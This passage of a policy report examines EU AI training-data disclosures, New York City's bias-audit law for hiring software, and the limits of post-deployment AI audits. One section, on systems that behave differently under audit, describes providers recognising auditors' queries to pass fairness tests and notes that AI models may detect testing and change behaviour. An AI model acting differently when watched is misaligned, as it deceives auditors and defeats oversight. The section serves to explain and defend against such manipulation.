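- Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. Without the version, nobody can look up which pages the archive contained.
- Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners do not know what to block.
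- Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them quite differently.

Confusion may explain some of these omissions. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of one central requirement, to list the "top 10 percent" of crawled domains, was unclear, but that does not explain leaving out every domain.

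The grades are most useful to officials for deciding which providers to question first. A provider can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the lab sets the weights by its own judgement and counts optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers who fill them in. The evaluators grade the document and cannot see the training data, so a summary with a high grade may still be false.

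### Confidential files

The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Many of the questions concerned copyright. An official with this documentation can compare the public summary with the provider's internal record, which readers of the summary alone cannot do.

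The file is still the provider's own account. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access alone does not reveal some of the provider's choices. A provider decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose these as decisions. Two providers could both report that their models passed, having set quite different tests. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make files easier to compare, but the AI Office would still have to run its own evaluation, which the Act allows, to find out whether a reported result is true.

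### Does disclosure discipline companies?

Supporters of disclosure duties expect companies to behave better when outsiders can see what they do. For this to work, the information has to be true, somebody has to read it, and the reader has to be able to act on it.

Companies have reasons not to lie. Whistleblowers, competitors and anyone who later sues can use a false public statement against them, and Wilson Sonsini warns clients that an inaccurate answer to the AI Office can itself lead to a fine. The more common problem is that statements are too vague to be false. Microsoft, according to the AI Accountability Lab, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it used them. When asked in another document whether it had trained its Phi-4 model on public data, it replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining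 to personal information". Penalties for false statements don't prevent answers like these. More precise questions would help, as would a rule that treats an evasive answer as a missing one.

A few specialists can read training summaries for everyone else, so it matters little that hardly any chatbot users will read them. The AI Accountability Lab's grades reached the press, and the Transparency Index led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each in its 2024 round. But a voluntary index depends on companies' cooperation, which fell sharply the next year. Specialists also have to find the documents, and the lab came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries partly by accident, after simple searches had failed. Notices and labels mostly avoid this problem because people see them while using the system or looking at the content.

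Readers differ most in their ability to act on what they read. Business customers seem to have influence. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high on average as the other nine for disclosing what goes into their models. A likely reason is that corporate buyers ask for this information and can buy elsewhere, although these companies may differ in other ways too. City governments can also refuse to buy, but both vendors and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret a detailed answer.

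Copyright holders are in a weaker position, as a pending case at the EU's Court of Justice shows. The publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court but does not bind it, Szpunar considers the questions about training inadmissible as hypothetical, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar considers the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible, partly because Gemini has presumably drawn on the articles to produce them. The publisher could see the answers but not the training data. A list of crawled domains might have supplied that information, though Szpunar also rejects the training questions because training is not an online use of a press publication.

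## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Local Law 144 relies on job applicants to read what employers disclose and act on it. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, so it has the longest record of any such law. That record is poor so far. Few employers have published audits, nobody knows how many were required to, and state auditors concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective.

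The law took effect in January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) did not begin enforcing it until 5 July 2023, after it had proposed rules twice and adopted a final version.

### What employers have to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Screening includes early stages such as sorting CVs. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs located at an office in New York City, even part-time, and fully remote jobs associated with an office there. It does not cover searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet applicants.

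The duty falls on the employer, not on the vendor that built the software. The vendor can still arrange the audit, and several employers can share one if each employer already using the tool contributes its own data. The data don't have to come from similar jobs, so a law firm could publish results that mostly describe applicants for warehouse work. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DCWP does not approve auditors.

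Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website a summary of the audit results, the audit date, the source of the data and the date it started using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them what characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

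A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so 30 days of use would cost an employer at most $44,000. A missing notice is also a separate violation. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order an employer to comply.

### The impact ratio

The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 200 of the men and 150 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75.

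| Group | Applicants | Put forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 0.75 |

In this example, a woman's chance of being put forward is three-quarters of a man's, a ratio of 0.75. The auditor does the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The software would have reached 0.8 by putting forward ten more women.

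Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose software gets a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, meets the audit requirement by publishing the figure. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. In an invented example in the city's rules, Asian women get a ratio of 0.33 from software that scores applicants for "culture fit", and Local Law 144 would not require the employer to stop using it.

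The "culture fit" example uses a second version of the ratio, for software that gives scores. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. This can hide large differences near the top. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 160 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

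The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit under Local Law 144 does not have to examine age. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal case over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

### Which tools the law covers

The statute applies to scores, classifications and recommendations that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

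Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions and a skills test and an interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. Consumer Reports points out that if the second employer's hiring manager in practice pays most attention to the score, it is not clear how anyone would find out. Applicants to the two companies might fill in identical forms without knowing that the law protects only one group.

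DCWP changed the definition while writing the rules. Its first proposal, in 2022, included software that an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final version dropped "modify". A manager who moves an applicant from third place to sixth because of the software's low score has arguably modified a conclusion without overruling it. Other changes widened the definition, such as the removal of a technical condition about how developers had refined the model.

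### What 155 students found

Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied the law a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

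The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had published both in a form that met the law as the researchers understood it.

These figures may look like a violation rate of about 95%, but they cannot show how many employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* gives seven possible reasons for a missing document:

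1. The employer uses no automated hiring tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.
4. It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit and has decided that publishing the results is too risky.
6. It sends notices by email or post, which the law allows.
7. It has posted the documents where hardly anyone would find them.

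The first and sixth are lawful, the second and fifth are not, and the third depends on whether the employer applied the definition correctly. To find out, an investigator would need to know what software the employer has and how much weight its managers give the output, neither of which appears on a website. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this problem.

The 14 audit reports that the students found among the 267 employers with jobs in the city could reflect either high or low compliance. If 20 of the employers used a tool that the law covers, including the 14 with audits, then 70% of those with a duty to publish had done so. If 140 used one, the figure would be 10%. Some of the 14 may also have had no duty to publish, since one company in the study posted an audit with a disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

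The researchers also asked the employers directly. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Most of the employers in the sample came from lists of companies that hire Cornell graduates or run large internship programmes, so the sample is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers from a pilot study that had searched for published audits, which probably raised the share with an audit. But the students did not submit applications, so they missed any notices that employers send only to applicants.

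The search produced clearer evidence that the disclosures were of little use to applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Some employers put the documents in a website's footer, others in an FAQ or a drop-down menu. None of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Applicants also could not compare the software's bias with that of human reviewers, because employers do not have to publish figures for the latter.

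### Why the published results look good

The audit reports in *Null Compliance* contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The researchers think it unlikely that this is because nearly all hiring software in the city treats groups fairly evenly. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to publish the audit.

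The auditors gave impressions, not a count, but employers do have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, or draw the attention of the federal regulator that handles employment discrimination. The researchers suggest that a company's lawyers might consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing such evidence. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and may have stopped using the tool in New York City.

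The definition also gives employers a lawful way to avoid publishing an audit. An employer that gets a bad audit result before it starts using the software can give the score no more weight than an interview, and the law won't apply. That might help applicants, since the biased score would count for less. But the audit would stay private, and the published audits would make hiring software look less biased than it is.

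In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report that population breakdowns in the published audits they collected led them to suspect that some of the data did not come from New York City. The law does not require local data. Both work for Eticas, an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law. They also note that auditors generally have to rely on data from their clients. The results call for further caution because auditors may leave out small groups, and some samples are too small to be informative.

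### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors tested whether a complaint about an employer would get through, which mattered because DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of their test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached DCWP.

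Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring software. Real complaints were very rare, and DCWP had not investigated why.

The Comptroller's auditors also checked DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

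This is good evidence that DCWP was missing problems in documents it already had, but much weaker evidence of how often employers break the law. The 17 were potential violations that nobody had fully investigated, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies were also unusual because researchers and campaigners had identified them by their published audits. Employers that publish nothing could have much worse compliance, or could have no duty to publish.

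DCWP had an arrangement to get technical advice on tools and compliance from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, and it had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations. DLA Piper reports that DCWP used neither when deciding whether companies had potentially violated the law. Enforcement actions were rare, and Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP did not follow up to make sure that companies had fixed the problems.

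### The agency's reply

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Six months earlier, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told a city council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that DCWP had consulted the technology office on the rules, had received few complaints, and took an "education-first approach".

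The agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and accepted another in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, more use of the technology office and closer review of published audits. Timko and Schmidt list three things that it declined to do:

- research why it receives so few complaints
- set up ways to look for violations beyond complaints
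- fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's auditors had found, though it might review some of them

The argument about resources is plausible. DCWP had a broad consumer and labour mandate and no extra money to enforce a technical law, and it may well have considered a law that drew hardly any complaints less urgent than unpaid wages. But limited resources do not explain why DCWP did not use the technology office's help.

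A low number of complaints to DCWP is weak evidence that violations are rare, because applicants often cannot tell whether an employer has used the software, and most of the test callers who tried to complain never reached the agency. The Comptroller has not shown that violations are widespread, but DCWP declined to do the research and proactive searches that could have settled the question.

Sources disagree about whether the agency lacked legal powers as well. *Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no proactive powers to investigate or demand documents. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The text of Local Law 144 does not mention subpoenas, so the disagreement may be partly about the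 agency's powers under other laws.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become much more aggressive since January 2026, when Sam Levine became commissioner under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

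Little of this activity has visibly involved Local Law 144. Gibson Dunn's April survey, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes cases about hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charge job seekers illegal fees, but none about a missing bias audit or notice. In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections and sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies. Local Law 144 also applies to such agencies, but the campaign targeted exploitative practices rather than hiring software. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of the law as "quiet" and warned employers not to mistake this for low risk.

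There are some signs that this may change. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the law's official web page, explains how to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, although these instructions may predate the Comptroller's report. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech on the city's AI strategy at the end of September. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated hiring and promotion tools affect employees. In November, WilmerHale advised companies to list such tools before DCWP contacts them. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress such risks, but the advice is sensible given the agency's new resources.

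The new division could probably analyse an employer's log of scores better than the old agency, but it would still need to know which employers to ask. DCWP replied to the Comptroller before Levine took over, so its refusal to look beyond complaints may not reflect current policy. However, there is no public sign that the agency has reversed that refusal.

### Proposals to repair the law

The main proposal in *Null Compliance* is to define the tools by what they do. The law could cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the result. An inspector would then only need to show that the employer uses the software, which is far easier than reconstructing how a manager weighed its output. The drawback is that employers who barely look at the score would also need an audit, so avoiding one would no longer be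 a reason to rely on the score less.

The researchers also recommend a central repository for audits in a standard format, which would make published reports easy to find and compare. Neither the repository nor a wider definition would reveal which employers use the software but have not published an audit. To find them, the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software. Failing to file would then be a violation, and DCWP could check a sample of the statements.

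Another option, which the researchers favour, is to set a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any threshold would be arbitrary and blunt. They also discuss a safe harbour, which would legally protect employers that publish their results. This would reduce the incentive to hide a bad audit, but it could deprive rejected applicants of evidence or a remedy, depending on how broad the protection was. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino instead suggest that regulators examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth and run the software themselves, so that auditors and their clients know someone might check the data.

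Other states have borrowed from the law without copying its audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to notify employees when they use AI for employment decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices to applicants and employees but no bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. That law also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims. Employers therefore have a reason to test their software if they expect good results, though they still have a reason to keep bad results private.

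## Why audits after deployment miss harms

Suppose an employer in New York City publishes an honest audit of its hiring software, and no group's impact ratio is below 0.8. The software may still treat some applicants badly. The clean result would show that it is harmless only if six things were true:

1. The auditor measured the right harm.
2. The auditor had enough access to find it.
3. The sample was large enough to reveal it.
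4. The employer uses the same system that the auditor tested.
5. The system behaved during the audit as it normally does.
6. The finding came in time to prevent harm.

An audit that finds a problem relies on far fewer assumptions than one that finds none. If an auditor shows that software marks down women, the result stands even if nobody checked for age discrimination. Faulty data or chance can still produce a false finding, but an audit that finds a problem is usually stronger evidence than one that doesn't.

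### Measuring the right harm

Auditors rarely find harms that nobody decided to look for, so an audit under Local Law 144 can miss age discrimination. Even when auditors study the right group of people, they can measure something that matters little to that group.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) discusses earlier tests for bias against African American English. One test gave language models pairs of tweets, one in the dialect and one in standard American English, and asked what adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences suited the writers. The models associated the dialect with crime and lower-prestige jobs. This is a worrying finding about the models, but it does not show whether a shopping chatbot gives speakers of the dialect worse answers.

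The tweets were also a problem, because the online workers who translated them into standard English often made them more formal or took out swear words. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more in the original than in its translation in over 10% of pairs. A model that responded badly to the originals may have been reacting partly to the swearing.

One audit compared the quality of answers that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave to requests in several English dialects. Rufus gave worse answers to requests in dialects whose speakers often face discrimination, and typing errors widened the gap. An auditor who checked only for insults and stereotypes could easily have missed this.

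Audits of whole companies can go wrong in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may correctly find that a model refuses harmful requests in a chat window, while another product that lets the same model use tools poses the greater risk. Or the public product may be secure while the company stores the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

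The main objection to broader audits is that no auditor can test for everything and every extra test can raise a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on perfectly fair software, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Stricter thresholds solve this but require more data. A narrow audit can therefore be sensible, as long as the report lists what the auditor did not test and readers don't treat the result as a general certificate.

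### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. "White-box" access is full internal access, which lets the auditor examine the model's weights and calculations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

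| Access | What it helps an auditor find |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Differences between groups, poor answers, and failures that a tester thinks to try |
| Internals | Rare failures, abilities that training has suppressed but not removed, and what information the model uses |
| Documents and data | Harmful training data, shortcuts in development, and problems the company already knew about |

An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs might make it fail. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures. This often finds strange inputs that no person would think of typing. The auditor can also train the model on a few new examples. If a dangerous ability quickly returns, the provider's safety training had only suppressed it.

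Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may change its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but learns only about the questions tried. An auditor with access to the model's internals can check whether its internal state distinguishes the two kinds of user at all. If it doesn't, that is better evidence that the chatbot will treat them alike on untested questions, but not proof, because the methods for reading internal states are still imperfect.

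Documents and data can reveal problems that barely affect test scores. For example, researchers found child sexual abuse material in widely used training sets by examining the data. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) looked at which people two celebrity-recognition services could name. About 74% of the names on Clarifai's list belonged to white people, compared with 37% on their estimate of Microsoft's list. They would have missed this difference if they had only measured how accurately the services recognised the famous people in their test set.

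*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the best case for query access. The same training data can produce models that behave quite differently, so auditors can't determine what a particular model does from its data or code. A query shows what that model did. Queries are cheap, work on any kind of system and expose few trade secrets. Google argued similarly in 2021 when it lobbied the EU on the AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

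The two papers disagree less than this suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as a minimum and accepts that queries cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. It differs from Casper and colleagues mainly on how often auditors need more access. Good data on outcomes are probably enough to audit impact ratios. A few well-chosen queries may prove that a system has a rare but disastrous failure, but even a great many cannot rule one out.

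Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model. Financial auditors already handle sensitive records under confidentiality rules.

Practice is still a long way behind these proposals. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of the leading models had the same access as ordinary users. They propose four levels of assurance:

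- **Limited:** a few weeks or months of queries to several versions of a system, with its safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents.
- **Moderate:** at least several months, with partial access to internals, interviews with staff, and repeats of some of the company's own tests.
- **High:** several years of oversight with full internal access and the authority to examine any area of concern.
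- **Very high:** continuous checks that could detect a company's active attempts to deceive the auditor.

In January 2026, they considered the first level achievable and thought the second could be ready by mid-year with some investment. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. Audits at the lower two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

### How large a sample an audit needs

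Suppose hiring software puts forward 20% of men and 16% of women, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,450

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% that the auditor chose. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap between the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, an auditor needs roughly four times as many people to detect a gap half as large.

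Many employers don't have 1,450 male and 1,450 female applicants in a year. With 200 of each, if the software puts forward men at a rate a quarter higher than women's, an auditor would have only about an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out a related flaw in New York's rules. They call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but a significance test can only reject the assumption that software is fair, not confirm it. If the auditor presumes that the software complies, the employer has a reason to provide as little data as possible, because a small sample is unlikely to overturn the presumption. The law could instead presume that software doesn't comply until the data show otherwise, which would give employers a reason to provide more. But a small employer could then fail even if its software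 was perfectly fair.

Auditors need much larger samples to detect rare failures. Suppose an auditor tests a medical chatbot 3,000 times and never sees a dangerous answer. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 uses would still have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing every test. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the chatbot fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. If people use it 10 million times, it could still give up to about 10,000 dangerous answers.

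The true number could also be zero, but the test can't confirm that. If the chatbot really failed once in 10,000 uses, 3,000 trials would miss the problem 74% of the time. The auditor would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to one failure in a million. The trials would also have to be independent and resemble real use, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions would meet neither condition.

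A good tester can find more failures by searching for them than by sampling at random, and may find a one-in-a-million failure in an afternoon. This is a strong argument for skilled testers and for access to internals. But if the search finds nothing, the auditor can't infer a failure rate, because the result depends on how well the tester searched. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system's other answers without further assumptions.

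### Missing data on protected groups

An employer can have thousands of applicants and still lack the data for an audit. Suppose 5,000 people apply and 2,000 of them state their race, including 1,200 who are white and 200 who are Black. If the software puts forward 20% of the white applicants and 16% of the Black applicants, the auditor would detect the difference less than 30% of the time. The auditor can't add the 3,000 applicants who left the question blank to the comparison, because New York's rules don't let auditors infer anyone's race or sex from other details.

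This rule is reasonable because guesses based on names are often wrong, and putting people in the wrong group usually makes the groups look more alike than they are. But leaving out applicants who decline to state their race can also distort the result, because they may differ from those who do.

The rules let auditors use test data, such as invented applications, when there is too little real data. An auditor can then create as many applicants from a small group as the statistics require, but someone has to decide what those applicants look like. If the invented CVs differ only in the applicant's name, the audit will miss software that marks down employment gaps, which may be more common among women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that different ways of building the test data can produce very different results.

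### Updates after the audit

Audit results go out of date quickly partly because of what Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift", meaning changes to a model's standing instructions, safety filters or access to tools. These changes can affect what users experience even if the model itself stays the same. A company may also run many versions of a model at once, so an audit of its best-known product may miss a riskier version that it offers to a few customers or uses internally.

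Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, report that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of whether it polarised users. In an earlier project, Meta gave researchers data containing errors that undermined published work. Both problems weakened the researchers' conclusions, though neither proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

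Repeating an audit after every update would be extremely expensive, and most updates probably wouldn't change the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors list the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as a company's safety culture. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated checks would track smaller changes. For now, assessments of the leading models are mostly one-off, and companies often update their systems without giving evaluators new access.

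This arrangement relies on someone noticing that a condition has changed. If only the company can see its updates, it also decides which ones count as major. Auditors could detect some changes themselves by recording a statistical "signature" of the model they tested and comparing it with the signature of the model the public uses.

### Systems that behave differently under audit

Companies can also prepare for a check they know is coming. According to a Reuters report on internal Meta documents (Carrier Management, 2025), Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements to see how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scam advertisements there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements a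 week, and none on the last four days of the effort.

Japan did not impose the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook". A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the tactic was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The spokesperson also said users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

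Meta's defence is partly right, since people in Japan no longer saw the deleted advertisements. But the searches had stopped being a fair sample, so regulators could not use them to estimate how many scams remained under words that few people searched for.

The regulators' searches were an informal check, but formal audits are vulnerable too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that auditors usually have to give companies advance notice. A company that can recognise the auditor's queries could give the auditor fairer answers than it gives everyone else. Godinot and colleagues show that altering a very small share of the answers can be enough to pass a fairness test. AI models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intends this.

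*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that AI systems are easier to test accurately than human recruiters, who can misreport how they would judge an application. This is true only if the company can't tell the auditor's queries from ordinary ones, and the paper lists manipulation as an open problem.

Two defences are promising. First, an auditor can collect reference cases independently, for example by recording the answers ordinary users get, and compare them with the answers in the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this works only if the reference cases stay secret, because a company that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and honest. Second, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions in a much larger set. The company has to answer all of them, and cryptography prevents it from learning which answers the auditor will use. It would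 have to falsify far more answers to hide the same unfairness, and would be more likely to get caught.

No one knows how often companies cheat in formal audits. Most of the research consists of proofs and simulations, which show what a dishonest company could do. Many companies surely don't try, and penalties for deceiving an auditor may deter others. But the defences cost little compared with the audit itself, so regulators can use them without first finding out how common cheating is. To do so, regulators need the power to impose these defences on a company that would prefer an easier test.

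### Findings that come too late

Around 2017, Facebook began to give emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when ranking posts. Its data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had looked at the training procedure in 2017 might have questioned the weights straight away.

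A yearly audit can be slow to catch a fault even when the audit works as intended. If a fault appears at a random moment between two audits, the next audit will begin six months later on average. The auditor then needs time to find the fault, and the company needs time to fix it.

Late findings can still help people who were harmed to claim compensation, and they can stop the same harm from continuing. Some harms are also very hard to find early. Nobody could have measured how angry posts would spread on Facebook without many people reacting to them.

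### Evidence that audits change products

The best evidence for audits after deployment comes from face-analysis software. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used pictures of members of parliament to test commercial services that guess gender from a photograph. Their study, *Gender Shades*, found that the services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. It named Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

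*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows, in percentage points, the gap in error rates between the groups for which each service worked best and worst.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
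| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall, so they did not make the service fairer by making it worse for others.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that a public audit can lead companies to fix a product. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their services to this particular test. Independent retesting still mattered, because IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident.

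*Saving Face* is a useful check on the theory that companies tuned their products to the test. In October 2019, Raji and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had named Microsoft and, in *Actionable Auditing*, Amazon, but none had covered Clarifai. The gap in guessing gender was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Microsoft's and Amazon's improvements therefore seem to have carried over to new faces.

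The improvement did not carry over to other tasks. When the services guessed people's ages, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the task that auditors have publicised. The figures are consistent with this, but there were only 20 celebrities in each group and nobody had measured the age gap before the audits. Clarifai, which had never faced such an audit, had a smaller gap of 11 points, although it was the least accurate on age overall.

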